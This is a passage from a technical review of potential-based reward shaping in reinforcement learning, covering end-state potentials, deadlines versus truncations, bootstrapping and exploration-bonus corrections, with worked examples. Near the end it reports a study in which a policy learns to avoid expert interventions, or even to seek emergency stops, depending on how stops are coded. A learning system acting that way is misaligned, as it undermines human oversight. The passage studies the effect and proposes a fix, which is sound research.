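Here max|Φ| is the largest absolute value of the potential. Each policy's end-state term lies within γ^T max|Φ| of zero, so the terms of two policies differ by at most 2γ^T max|Φ|. Shaping can therefore change the best policy only if another policy's original return was within that amount of the best, and a planner that solves the shaped task exactly loses at most that amount of the original return. The table gives γ^T for several settings and the resulting limit when the potential lies between −1 and 1.

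| Discount factor | Steps, T | γ^T | Largest change in a gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.605 | 1.21 |
| 0.98 | 70 | 0.243 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 324 | 0.039 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 1000 | 0.00004 | 0.00009 |
| 0.999 | 1000 | 0.368 | 0.74 |
| 1 (undiscounted) | any | 1 | 2 |

The weight of the final potential halves every 69 steps at γ = 0.99 and every 693 steps at γ = 0.999. To preserve a lead of 0.01 with this potential, an episode needs 528 steps at γ = 0.99 and 5,296 at γ = 0.999, so 1,000 steps is ample at the lower value and far too short at the higher one. Without discounting, the weight doesn't shrink, so no episode is long enough.

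The size of the potential matters as much as episode length, and a potential modelled on V* can be large. If the task reward is at most 1 per step, V* can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 1,000 at γ = 0.999. With a potential that large, the bound for a 1,000-step episode is about 735, which exceeds the highest possible task return of about 632, so the bound guarantees nothing. At γ = 0.99, the corresponding potential reaches only 100, and the bound for 1,000 steps is below 0.01.

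Adding a constant to the potential does not change the gap between two policies here, so using the potential's range instead of its largest absolute value can give a tighter bound. Shaping changes the gap by at most γ^T times the difference between the highest and lowest potential. For a potential that ranges from 0 to 1, this bound is half the limit in the table.

In the lava grid, some episodes end in the goal or the lava and others at the time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar calculate the effect of adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state while leaving the goal and the lava at zero. The shaping total falls by c in episodes that reach the goal or the lava, and by c(1 − γ^324) in those that run out of time. Adding a constant can therefore change the gap between two policies by up to γ^324 × c, or about 0.04c. This change is small for c = 1 but not for c = 100, even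 though the constant does not change the differences in potential between non-terminal cells.

A long time limit does not reduce the distortion from non-zero potentials at endings the agent can reach early. The bound holds only if every non-zero end-state term arrives at step T. In the two-goal example, the episode ends after one step, so the end-state term has a weight of γ whatever the time limit.

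Shaping can change the optimal behavior even when γ^T is small, because rewards near the end of the episode are discounted by a similar amount. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a robot earns 0.1 per step at a workbench with a potential of 0. A charging dock has a potential of 1, and the robot earns nothing on the way there or at the dock. The task lasts T steps, and the robot knows how many remain. If the dock is nine moves away, a robot that leaves nine steps before the end gives up about 0.947γ^T in reward and gains γ^T from shaping. Leaving therefore gives a higher shaped return than staying, however small γ^T is.

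This calculation gives the same result for every T, because discounting shrinks the last few rewards as much as it shrinks the final potential. The robot therefore still abandons its work in a longer episode, but the loss discounted to the start of the episode is smaller. At γ = 0.99, it falls from about 0.57 in a 50-step episode to about 0.00004 in a 1,000-step one. The undiscounted loss is nine steps of work per episode in both cases.

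### Can a finite horizon be long enough?

Eck and colleagues showed in 2016, for planning with incomplete information, that shaping with non-zero final potentials stops affecting the choice of policy as the horizon approaches infinity. Grześ regards this as complementary to his own result, a correction that works at any horizon. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Giuseppe Canonaco and colleagues, 2024) examines how long a finite horizon has to be and whether some tasks need no correction.

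Their first theorem concerns tasks in which the only reward is for reaching a goal. Shaping preserves the ranking of all policies that reach the goal within the horizon of H steps. As in the case of a constant end potential above, these policies all end in the same place, so shaping multiplies their returns by a common factor. A policy that doesn't reach the goal in time earns nothing from the task, and shaping cannot make it rank above those that do if the goal has the highest potential of all states.

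The theorem as stated requires only a bounded potential, but the proof also depends on the potential being highest at the goal and the factor being positive. Suppose the goal is worth 1 and has a potential of −2, the highest of any state. Arriving is then worth 1 − 2γ, which is −0.98 at γ = 0.99, so slower arrival is better than faster arrival. A potential that is never negative avoids this, and Canonaco and colleagues assume one in their second theorem.

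Another restriction is that the policies must be certain to reach the goal in time. Suppose one route succeeds on the last permitted step with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the agent far from the goal, at a potential of 0. Another succeeds with probability 0.5 and otherwise leaves the agent close to the goal, at a potential of 0.9. The goal is worth 1 and has a potential of 1. With γ = 0.98, and leaving out the discounting that both routes share, the shaped values are 1.19 for the first route and 1.43 for the second. The second route has the higher shaped value even though it fails more often, because its failures end at a higher potential.

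The second theorem covers tasks of any kind. Let the potential lie between 0 and B, let the reward on each step lie between 0 and R, and let Δ be the smallest gap between any two policies with different values in the endless task. The shaped task with horizon H ranks the policies in the same order as the endless, unshaped task if

γ^H < Δ / (B + R/(1 − γ)).

The B in the denominator accounts for the end-state term. The other part, R/(1 − γ), covers the task rewards that the agent misses because the episode stops. Missing them would distort the ranking even without shaping. If only the best policy needs to be preserved, Δ can be its lead over the second-best one.

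With B = 1, R = 1, γ = 0.99 and a lead of 0.01, the condition requires 918 steps. The end-state term alone would require 459, so the other half of the required length is unrelated to shaping.

Canonaco and colleagues call the condition for the full ranking very restrictive. No finite horizon satisfies it if the comparison includes all policies that sometimes act at random. A policy that takes the best action with probability 0.999 and a random one otherwise is slightly worse than the best policy, and raising that probability makes the gap as small as one likes, so Δ is zero. The condition is useful when the comparison covers a finite set of policies, such as those that always choose the same action in the same state. The robot that leaves for the dock is outside that set because its choice at the workbench depends on the time.

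The main test of the goal theorem was a navigation task with eight rooms. The agent had to get from the top-left room to the right-most one in at most 70 steps, with γ = 0.98, and 4% of its actions failed and led to a random move. The potential came from a simplified map of only the rooms and their connections. Over ten runs, a Q-learning agent with ordinary shaping performed better than the method from *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*. That method trains a second learner to avoid the bias, which roughly doubles the computation.

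Canonaco and colleagues attribute this to the absence of bias in goal tasks. The horizon cannot explain it, since 0.98^70 is 0.243, which leaves about a quarter of the final potential. Their goal theorem is a better explanation, although random moves mean that even a good policy may occasionally run out of time. The experiment compared two different algorithms and did not include a run with ordinary shaping and the final potential set to zero. It therefore shows that uncorrected shaping can work well in a task of this kind, but not how much the end-state term contributed.

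They also tested shaping on three Atari games, which are not single-goal tasks. It improved the scores of a simple neural network in all three. In Q*Bert, the shaped agent matched a more specialised network after about a quarter of the interactions. In Venture it did far better than the alternatives, and in Freeway it remained behind the specialised network. These gains are evidence that the potentials are useful guides, but they provide little evidence about the horizon condition, because the implementation departed from exact shaping. In Q*Bert, it replaced shaping rewards of 0 with 0.1 for some moves, and in Venture it multiplied the shaping reward by 1,000. That multiplication is equivalent to making the potential 1,000 times as large, so the end-state term grows by the same factor. At γ = 0.99, an episode needs about 690 more steps to discount that term back to its former size.

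## How is the distortion removed when the task really ends?

A longer horizon shrinks the end-state term without removing it, and only in episodes that last the whole horizon. When an episode ends because the task is over, the designer can remove the term completely by setting the end state's potential to zero. Researchers took some time to settle on this rule, and a nearly identical correction does not work.

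### From a zero reward to a zero potential

Part of the rule already existed in 1999. Klassen's account of the theorem defines the shaping reward only for moves out of ordinary states. In undiscounted tasks, it also gives the absorbing state zero potential, but this is needed only for the identity V′ = V − Φ, and the guarantee about policies holds without it. In one of Klassen's examples, the goal has a potential of 9, which adds 9 to the return of every policy that reaches it and leaves their order unchanged.

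Grześ reads the 1999 paper as requiring that, without discounting, the shaping rewards in all goal states be zero. This doesn't guarantee the right policy when a task has several goals. In his example, one goal has a potential of 1000 and the other has a potential of 10. An agent that stays in either goal receives a shaping reward of zero (1000 − 1000 or 10 − 10), so the example meets the requirement, but shaping still makes the wrong policy optimal.

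The 1999 setting can handle several goals if each leads to a common absorbing state with zero potential. The extra move from a goal g to that state then has a shaping reward of −Φ(g), which cancels what the agent gained by entering g. Training code that stops the episode at the goal omits this move.

In his 2010 thesis, Grześ proposed setting the shaping reward of the last move to zero. This repairs the two-goal example, because the agent chooses between the goals from a single state and the choice no longer earns any shaping reward. But it fails in general, as he acknowledged in 2017. If the last of N moves has no shaping reward, the other N − 1 add up to

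γ^(N−1) Φ(s_(N−1)) − Φ(s₀).

The shaped return now includes the potential of the state before the end state, in place of the end state's own potential. Suppose the agent must pass through a different corridor cell to reach each goal. The cell before the worthless goal has a potential of 1000, and the cell before the goal worth 100 has a potential of 10. At γ = 0.99, with a starting potential of 0, the route to the worthless goal has a shaped return of 990, and the route to the other has 9.9 + 99 = 108.9. The agent again prefers the worthless goal.

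Grześ's 2017 rule changes the potential instead of the reward. With Φ(s_N) = 0, the last shaping reward is

γ × 0 − Φ(s_(N−1)) = −Φ(s_(N−1)),

which cancels the remaining term exactly. The table compares the three versions on a path of three moves with γ = 0.9 and potentials of 2, 4, 6 and 10.

| Move | Usual formula | Last reward set to zero | End potential set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
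| s₁ to s₂ | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| s₂ to s₃ | 3.0 | 0 | −6.0 |
| Discounted total | 5.29 | 2.86 | −2.00 |
| Formula for the total | γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) | γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀) | −Φ(s₀) |

After two moves, the agent's discounted shaping rewards total 2.86. The last move subtracts 6, or 4.86 after discounting, which brings the total to −2. Any other path from the same start also gives −2, whatever its length and wherever it ends. In the corridor example, the rule restores the two returns to their unshaped values of 0 and 99.

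The rule also keeps shaping from distorting decisions in the middle of an episode, because the shaping rewards from any state s_t onwards add up to −Φ(s_t), whichever action the agent takes next. It removes the conflict with the Bellman-equation proof, because the shaped value of an end state is now 0 in both the proof and the algorithms. The bad equilibrium in the coordination game disappears too, because the potential M is no longer part of anyone's return.

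Grześ describes the last shaping reward as restoring a balance. If the potential rose along the way, the last reward takes back what the agent gained, and if the potential fell, it returns what the agent lost. This is right when the potential starts at zero, but in general the sign of the last reward depends only on the potential of the state before the end. An agent that moves through potentials of 10, 8 and 6 loses shaping reward at each step, yet its last shaping reward is still −6.

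### Deadlines and potentials that change with time

The designer can set the potentials of goals and lava pits to zero, but a deadline can make any state the last. Grześ therefore sets the potential to zero only for the state in which a particular trajectory stops. The same state can keep its usual potential when a trajectory passes through it before ending. If the designer instead permanently zeroed the potential of every state where an episode had ever ended, the guidance would gradually disappear.

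For a deadline after T steps, this amounts to a potential that depends on time:

Φ(s, t) = Φ(s) if t < T, and Φ(s, T) = 0.

The shaping reward for the move from s at time t to s′ at time t + 1 is then

F = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t).

In *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024) write Grześ's rule in this form and point out that it also covers episodes of varying length, where the final time is whenever the episode ends.

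The 1999 theorem assumes a fixed potential, but Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the potential may change over time, which allows it to drop to zero at time T. Bahrpeyma sets out two conditions. First, each shaping reward must use the potential of s when the agent leaves it and the potential of s′ when the agent arrives. The agent's next move starts from s′ at that same moment, so the same number appears in the next shaping reward with the opposite sign, and the two cancel. Second, the final potential must not depend on the agent's actions, and setting it to zero at time T ensures this.

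If the code uses the potential at time t for both the current and the next state, the zero at time T never enters the calculation, so the end-state term comes back.

Bahrpeyma adds that the guarantee holds for a task in which time is part of the state. This adds no restriction when the task has a deadline, because the remaining time belongs to the state anyway. Φ(s, t) is then an ordinary potential that is zero in every state where no time is left.

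The robot in the earlier example abandoned its workbench to be at a charging dock when time ran out. Under the time-dependent rule, the robot's shaping rewards add up to 0 whether it stays or leaves, because the workbench has a potential of 0. Leaving would only lose it nine steps of work, so the best policy is to stay.

If the robot does not have the time as an input, its shaping rewards still add up to the same total in every episode, so the correction does not distort the comparison between the policies it can follow. But the penalty on the last step becomes hard to predict. At γ = 0.99, waiting at the dock, which has a potential of 1, gives a shaping reward of −0.01 on most steps and −1 on the last. The robot cannot tell these steps apart, so the penalty adds noise to what it learns about the dock.

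### Does the final charge hide the goal?

The obvious objection to a zero end potential is that it subtracts the most from the agent's reward just when the agent succeeds. On the simplified lava grid, suppose the potential rises by 1/12 with each move, from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal. With the usual formula, the move into the goal earns 1 + 0.99 − 0.917, or about 1.07. With the goal's potential set to zero, it earns 1 − 0.917, or about 0.08. If the designer then doubles the potential elsewhere, the move earns about −0.83, so the agent appears to be penalized for reaching the goal.

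This does not change what the agent should do. On the shortest route, its shaped return is 0.895, the same as without shaping, because it collected the missing part of the goal's reward on earlier moves. With the ideal potential, V*, the move into the goal earns 1 − 1 = 0, as does every other move on the shortest route. Any move that wastes time earns less than 0, so the agent can find the best route by avoiding negative rewards.

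The objection is stronger for an agent that has barely begun to learn. If its value estimates all start at zero, a move with a reward of −0.83 looks worse than one it has not tried, so it may turn back next to the goal. It has to learn that the earlier rewards came from approaching the goal and that the alternatives are worse. Müller and Kudenko's warning about large rewards on the last step also applies here.

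The designer can keep terminal potentials at zero without penalizing the move into the goal. Subtracting 1 from the potential of every non-terminal cell gives potentials that range from −1 at the start to −1/12 next to the goal. The move into the goal then earns 1 + 1/12, or about 1.08, and the best policy does not change. However, moving into the lava also earns a positive shaping reward, because the lava's potential is zero too.

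For a deadline, the designer can let the potential fade instead of dropping it all at once. One choice is

Φ(s, t) = Φ(s) × (T − t)/T.

In a 50-step task, a robot that waits at the dock receives a final penalty of 0.02 instead of 1, because its potential has already fallen to 1/50 by the last step. It receives the rest of the penalty in small amounts along the way. The 2012 result also permits this, and a promising state is worth less when little time remains. However, the shaping gives weaker guidance towards the end of the episode.

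### Charging for exploration bonuses at the last step

The amount subtracted at the end can be far larger when the added reward is not a difference in potential. Many agents receive *intrinsic motivation*, a bonus that the training system generates itself, usually for visiting unfamiliar states. This bonus may depend on the agent's whole history so far, and it can give the agent more reward for exploring than for finishing the task.

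Forbes, Gupta and colleagues developed a correction called Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its bonuses F₀, F₁ and so on as usual until the last of its N steps. On that step, its added reward is

−(F₀ + γF₁ + … + γ^(N−2) F_(N−2)) / γ^(N−1).

On the last step, N, the agent receives a penalty equal to the discounted total of all earlier bonuses divided by γ^(N−1). Discounting multiplies this penalty by γ^(N−1), which cancels the denominator, so the discounted sum of the added rewards is always zero. For example, three bonuses of 1 at γ = 0.9 have a discounted total of 2.71, so the penalty on the fourth step is 2.71/0.729, or about 3.72.

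This correction does not set the final potential to zero. If we write the bonuses as differences in a potential, positive bonuses give the end state a large negative potential. The correction still works because a zero end potential is sufficient, but not necessary, to keep the best policies the same. Forbes and colleagues prove that these policies stay the same if, from every step onwards, the expected total of the remaining shaping rewards does not depend on the agent's current action. Under PBIM, that total is minus the bonuses the agent has already received, adjusted for discounting, which its current action cannot change. The proof requires that a bonus never depend on later actions. This excludes *empowerment*, which rewards states according to how much influence the agent's future actions have there.

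Dividing by γ^(N−1) makes the penalty on the last step grow with the length of the episode. The table shows how much a bonus of 1 on the first step adds to that penalty.

| Discount factor | Steps, N | Added to the final charge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50 | 1.6 |
| 0.995 | 640 | 25 |
| 0.99 | 640 | 615 |
| 0.999 | 4,500 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 4,500 | 4.3 × 10¹⁹ |

Ordinary potential-based shaping with a zero end potential doesn't have this problem. An agent that stays in a state with a positive potential gets a shaping reward of −(1 − γ)Φ(s) on every step, so the penalty for staying doesn't build up until the end. The penalty on the last step is Φ(s_(N−1)), however long the episode was.

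Even a moderate final deduction can mislead an agent early in training. Exploration bonuses are nearly always positive, so the last reward is very negative. Forbes and colleagues warn that the agent may therefore learn to assign low values to states it reaches late in an episode, which are often the ones it needs to find in a task that requires exploration. Their normalised version subtracts the average of recent bonuses from each new one. This keeps the adjusted bonuses close to zero on average, and so the final deduction too.

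They do see an advantage in waiting until the end. If the deduction came soon after the bonus, the agent would quickly learn that bonuses bring no lasting gain and stop pursuing them. A late deduction lets it pursue them for longer before it learns this.

### Spreading the charge over the episode

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, an extended paper from the same group, generalises the correction to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM). The designer can choose when to charge for each bonus, provided that the agent pays for it in full exactly once and never before receiving it. In the version that the group tested, the charge comes D steps after the bonus. Between step D and the last step, the added reward is

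F_t − F_(t−D)/γ^D.

If the episode ends first, the last step settles whatever is still unpaid. That can only be the most recent D bonuses:

−(F_(N−1−D)/γ^D + … + F_(N−2)/γ).

With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, the final deduction is at most 10.6 times the largest bonus, however long the episode is. With D = 0, each bonus is cancelled immediately, so the agent receives no added reward. When D is at least N − 1, all the deductions fall on the last step, and GRM is the same as PBIM.

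The main test used DoorKey, a small grid where the agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal that gives a reward of 1 within 640 steps. The bonus was α divided by the number of visits to the current position in that episode, counted separately with and without the key. Each method trained for 10 million steps at three settings of α and γ. In the mildest setting, α = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, the loss from delay is large compared with the bonus. At α = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, stalling can increase the agent's return, because next to the goal one step of delay loses 0.005 of the goal reward, while a second visit to the same cell earns 0.01.

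The table gives the mean number of steps per episode at the end of training. "Failed" means that episodes averaged about 635 steps, so the agent hardly ever reached the goal.

| Added reward | α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | failed | failed |
| Bonus, uncorrected | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM, plain | 37.1 | failed | failed |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
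| GRM with D = 10, plain | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM with D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM with D = 1, plain | 36.2 | failed | 35.7 |
| GRM with D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

In the two harder settings, the agents needed some bonus to learn the task, but with the uncorrected bonus they took about 60 steps, while other agents needed fewer than 40. Plain PBIM removed the incentive to stall, but agents trained with it did no better than agents with no bonus. With normalised PBIM, the agents learned the task but still took over 50 steps. All the corrected versions have the same best policies in theory, so the differences between them come from how easily the agents learned.

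The results therefore support the objection that a large final charge interferes with learning. Plain GRM with D = 10 succeeded in both settings where plain PBIM failed, and the two methods differ mainly in how long the charges accumulate. The experiment seems to have used one training run per method and setting, spread over 16 parallel copies of the environment, so differences of a step or two mean little, but the large gaps are more convincing.

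In the mildest setting, training converged after 1.46 million steps with the uncorrected bonus, compared with 1.67 million with normalised PBIM. Forbes and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to ignore the bonuses before it had fully solved the task.

A delay of ten steps is not best for every task. In one task, the agent walks along a cliff to a goal, which it reaches easily without any bonus. Over ten runs, both versions of GRM with D = 1 consistently found the shortest route. Plain GRM with D = 10 took the least efficient routes in the final tests.

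### Avoiding a final charge altogether

In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried these corrections on a much longer task, the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player explores a series of dangerous rooms and rarely scores. Their agent received a bonus from random network distillation for observations that a second network could not yet predict well. Episodes lasted up to 4,500 steps, and the discount factor for the bonus was 0.99.

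Agents trained with PBIM never scored a point, with or without normalisation. Rewards on the order of 10¹⁹ appeared at the ends of long episodes, and the agent's policy almost immediately converged to standing still on every step. Forbes and colleagues ran each version only once, but the values in the formula are so large that the failure is unlikely to be due to chance. Normalisation did not help enough because even a small error in the average bonus grows by the same factor. They conclude that PBIM is suitable only for shorter episodes with discount factors close to 1. The longest episodes in which it had sped up learning were those of DoorKey, at 640 steps.

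GRM avoids these enormous deductions when the delay is short. In single trial runs with a range of delays, shorter ones consistently did better, and the full comparison used D = 1. Over ten runs, GRM still scored lower than the uncorrected bonus, both with normalisation (p = 0.009) and without (p = 0.031). A correction can therefore fail even without a large final deduction, perhaps because subtracting each bonus one step later leaves little to encourage the agent to explore.

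Their alternative, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), has no final charge. It adjusts a bonus only when the bonus would change whether an action looks better or worse than the agent's current policy. The agent keeps separate value estimates for the task reward and for the bonuses. At each step, the method compares the combined value of the state with that of the action:

X = [V_task(s) + V_bonus(s)] − [Q_task(s, a) + F + γV_bonus(s′)].

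If the action is worse than the current policy by the task reward alone, X should be positive. If X isn't positive in this case, the method adds X − ε to the bonus, where ε is a tiny positive number, so that the action looks slightly worse again. If the action is at least as good as the current policy by the task reward alone and X is positive, the method adds X so that the action doesn't look worse. Otherwise, it doesn't change the bonus.

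Suppose an action has a task value of 4 in a state whose task value is 5. Future bonuses are worth 2 from the current state and 1.5, after discounting, from the next state. With a bonus of 3, the action's combined value is 4 + 3 + 1.5 = 8.5 and the state's is 5 + 2 = 7, so X is 7 − 8.5 = −1.5. The method cuts the bonus to just under 1.5, which lowers the action's combined value to just under 7. With a bonus of 1, the action's combined value would be 6.5, which is already below 7, so the method would leave the bonus unchanged.

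The size of an adjustment in this formula depends on the value estimates, which need not increase with the number of steps the agent has taken. The agent can also keep bonuses whose total differs between policies, as long as they do not reverse the choice between a good action and a bad one.

Three versions of ADOPS outscored PBIM and GRM on *Montezuma's Revenge*. The best version phased in the adjustments during training because the early value estimates were poor, and it also beat the uncorrected bonus, with 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). This is modest evidence from a single game. The guarantee for ADOPS is also weaker in practice than the one for a zero end potential, which requires only that the designer know when the episode has ended. The ADOPS proof assumes accurate values, which a real agent has to estimate as it learns. It also assumes a learning algorithm that does not settle on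 a policy when changing one action would clearly improve it.

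## What should happen to the potential when a time limit cuts an episode?

Grześ sets the potential to zero wherever a trajectory stops, including at a time limit. Khabibullaev and Dandekar keep the usual potential when the 324-step limit cuts an episode on the lava grid. The two rules suit learners that make different assumptions about what comes after the cut, so they don't conflict.

The potential at a time limit has to be treated the same way as the rewards the learner would have earned afterwards. Grześ's learner gives the last state a value of zero, as if no rewards followed it, so the potential there has to be zero too. Khabibullaev and Dandekar, in analyzing the learner's updates, assume that it bootstraps correctly at the time limit. Its own estimate then replaces the rewards it would have earned after step 324, so the last state keeps its potential.

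### Four ways to handle the last state

Suppose a time limit stops an episode after T steps, in state s_T. The discounted shaping rewards then add up to γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the last potential to zero, they add up to −Φ(s₀) instead.

A learner that bootstraps also adds its estimate of the value of s_T, discounted by γ^T. Because the learner trains on shaped rewards, an accurate estimate is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), and the discounted term is γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)]. A learner that does not bootstrap leaves this term out.

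If the designer keeps the potential and the learner bootstraps, the potential cancels:

γ^T Φ(s_T) + γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] = γ^T V(s_T).

If the designer keeps the potential of the state where the episode is cut and the learner bootstraps from that state, the return includes exactly the task reward that the agent would have gone on to earn, which is correct for a truncation. If the designer sets the potential to zero and the learner does not bootstrap, the return includes nothing from after the cut, which is correct for a deadline.

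The other two combinations are wrong for both kinds of time limit. Keeping the potential without bootstrapping adds the end-state term, γ^T Φ(s_T), back to the return. Setting the potential to zero while bootstrapping leaves γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)], which is too low by γ^T Φ(s_T).

Suppose a robot starts in a corridor and moves into either a north or a south workshop. It earns 0.1 for that move and 0.1 for every later step in either workshop. At γ = 0.99, each workshop is therefore worth 0.1/0.01 = 10. The designer gives the corridor a potential of 0, the north workshop 8 and the south workshop 2. Training episodes stop after 100 steps, by which time the robot's discounted total is 6.34 in either workshop. The table shows what each combination adds to that total.

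| Potential at the cut | Bootstrapping | Amount added | North, Φ = 8 | South, Φ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | γ^T V(s_T) | 3.66 | 3.66 |
| Zero | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kept | No | γ^T Φ(s_T) | 2.93 | 0.73 |
| Zero | Yes | γ^T [V(s_T) − Φ(s_T)] | 0.73 | 2.93 |

The workshops are equally good, so any difference between the last two columns is an error. Keeping the potential without bootstrapping favours the north workshop by 2.93 to 0.73. Setting it to zero while bootstrapping favours the south workshop by the same amounts.

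The cancellation also works within a single update. On the last step, the learner's target is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] = r + γV(s′) − Φ(s),

which is the unshaped target minus the potential of the current state, as the identity V′ = V − Φ requires. Khabibullaev and Dandekar draw the consequence for algorithms that learn from the gap between the target and the current estimate. If the current estimate is also V − Φ, shaping leaves that gap unchanged. They add that this is exact only if the training code does not rescale rewards, which theirs does.

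Müller and Kudenko point out that the next transition would normally subtract the last state's potential. The zero-potential rule makes up for that subtraction when the episode ends and there is no next transition. A learner that bootstraps at a time limit already includes the subtraction in its estimate, V − Φ, so setting the potential to zero as well subtracts it twice.

This mistake is easy to make, because *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* states the rule for the last time step of an episode without distinguishing between reasons for stopping. Bahrpeyma states the rule for terminal states, and warns that a designer who learns the potential from data must explicitly set it to zero there. A designer who sets it to zero in the last state of every episode, and uses a learner that bootstraps at time limits, gets the combination that favours the south workshop.

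The one exception is a learner that keeps a separate estimate of the unshaped value V and adds γ^T V(s_T) at a truncation. This term already covers all the missing reward, so the last potential should be zero.

### When the learner has to find the values itself

The table's figures are for a learner whose estimates already equal V − Φ, which isn't the case at the start of training. If the estimates are all zero, bootstrapping adds nothing, and keeping the potential gives 2.93 and 0.73, the same as without bootstrapping. This error disappears as the estimates approach V − Φ. If the potential is set to zero at the cut instead, there is no error at first, but one appears as the estimates improve.

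The wrong combinations also distort the value estimates. Suppose the robot cannot see the clock and spends the last 99 steps of each episode in the north workshop. If the potential is zero at the cut, the shaping reward is 0.99 × 8 − 8 = −0.08 on the first 98 of those steps and −8 on the last, an average of −0.16. Adding the task reward of 0.1 per step brings the average to −0.06. A learner that bootstraps on every step treats this reward as continuing for ever, so its estimate settles at −6, while the correct shaped value is 10 − 8 = 2.

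When the robot chooses a workshop from the corridor, it compares each workshop's potential plus its learned shaped value, because it receives the potential on entering. The correct sum is 10 for both workshops. The next table gives the sum under each combination after the estimates have settled, for limits of 100 and 1,000 steps.

| Potential at the cut | Bootstrapping | North, 100 steps | South, 100 steps | North, 1,000 steps | South, 1,000 steps |
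|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Yes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Zero | No | 5 | 5 | 9.10 | 9.10 |
| Kept | No | 9 | 6 | 9.82 | 9.28 |
| Zero | Yes | 2 | 8 | 9.21 | 9.80 |

At 100 steps, setting the potential to zero while bootstrapping puts the south workshop ahead by 6, compared with 2.2 in the earlier table. The robot would choose the south workshop even if the north one gave a reward of 0.15 per step.

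A limit of 1,000 steps reduces the errors, but by much less than we would expect from discounting alone. The final potential by then hardly affects the return from the start of the episode, yet the learned sums still differ by more than 0.5. The robot can't distinguish the step before the cut from any other step in the workshop, so the error on that step enters its estimate for the whole workshop. Bootstrapping then carries the error back to the corridor. The bound of 2γ^T max|Φ| on the change in returns between policies doesn't limit the errors of a learner that bootstraps and can't observe the time step.

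### Deadline or truncation?

The modern treatment of this choice comes from Pardo and colleagues. In 2017 they proposed showing the agent the remaining time when the limit is a deadline, and bootstrapping at the limit (*partial-episode bootstrapping*) when it is a truncation. They credit part of the idea to Harada, who showed in 1997 why a learner needs the remaining time in a time-limited task and co-wrote the shaping theorem two years later.

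The environment alone does not determine which remedy is right. Pardo and colleagues tested both on Hopper, a task in which a simulated one-legged robot earns reward mainly for moving forward. When they treated a limit of 300 steps as a deadline, the agent learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out. This is sensible if only the distance covered in 300 steps matters, but bad for a robot that has to continue, because it would fall over in the next few steps. When they treated the limit as a truncation, the agent learned to keep hopping.

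The designer therefore has to decide whether the time limit will still apply when the trained policy is in use. If it will, the limit is a deadline, and the potential should be zero when time runs out. If the limit exists only to restart training, it is a truncation, and the designer should keep the potential. For example, a ten-minute limit on a delivery robot's episodes is a truncation if it was chosen for convenience in training, but a deadline if the building locks its doors after ten minutes.

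The lava grid is harder to classify than its simplified version. In the simplified grid, the goal is worth 1 whenever the agent arrives, so the 324-step limit is a truncation and keeping the potential is right. In the experiment, the reward for reaching the goal is

1 − 0.9 × (steps taken/324),

which falls to 0.1 at the limit and would turn negative after 360 steps. The evaluation also counts running out of time as a failure. There is a good case for calling this a deadline, in which case the potential should be zero at step 324 and the agent should see the clock. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agent has neither a clock nor a memory, so it cannot tell how much the goal is still worth. Whichever way the designer classifies the limit, the last potential has little effect on the discounted return after 324 steps.

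Episodes can be cut for reasons other than a time limit. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) considers a system in which an expert can press an emergency stop while a policy is running. If the stop is marked as a termination, the learner treats all later reward as zero. When the policy could have earned positive reward by continuing, the stop therefore acts as a penalty, even if the designer never specified one.

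An experiment in the paper isolates this effect by giving the learner no reward or penalty for interventions but marking each one as a termination during training. The policy still learned to avoid interventions almost regardless of the consequences, and its success rate collapsed because it moved too far from the competent policy it had started with. The paper's solution is to end the episode but keep the next state's value in the update, as for a truncation. With shaping, the designer should also keep the potential at such a stop, for the same reason as at a time limit.

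The effect of the missing value depends on its sign. If every step gives a reward of −1, stopping early spares the agent future penalties, so marking an emergency stop as a termination would make the agent seek it out. An ordinary time limit gives less opportunity for this, because the agent cannot make the limit arrive sooner.

### Why the agent has to see a deadline

A hidden deadline makes the task *non-Markov* from the agent's point of view, so it is no longer an MDP. In the workshop, the same action leads to another step of work at time 50 but ends the episode at time 99. The outcome depends on the time, but the agent observes only the workshop.

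Pardo and colleagues describe a task with a deadline as T copies of the environment, one for each time step, followed by a final copy in which the episode is over. Every action moves the agent to the next copy. An agent that can't observe the time can't tell the copies apart, a problem known as *state aliasing*, so it can only treat the deadline as a chance event that might end the episode in any state.

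The agent also can't learn a fixed probability that the time limit will end the episode in a given cell, because the apparent probability depends on its own behaviour. An agent that spends the whole episode in its starting cell finds that a fraction 1/T of its steps there end the episode. An agent that always leaves at once never sees an episode end in that cell, if T is greater than 1. If the first agent switches to the second agent's policy, its estimate of the probability for the starting cell becomes wrong even though the environment has not changed.

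The effect on the learned values is large. In the grid with rewards of 50 and 20 described earlier, Pardo and colleagues worked out what happens to an agent that has no clock and treats the three-step limit as a termination. Next to the better goal, its estimate is correct at 49. Further away, one in three of its training steps runs into the limit, so the estimate for a cell becomes

v(s) = ⅔(−1 + γ max v(s′)) + ⅓(−1).

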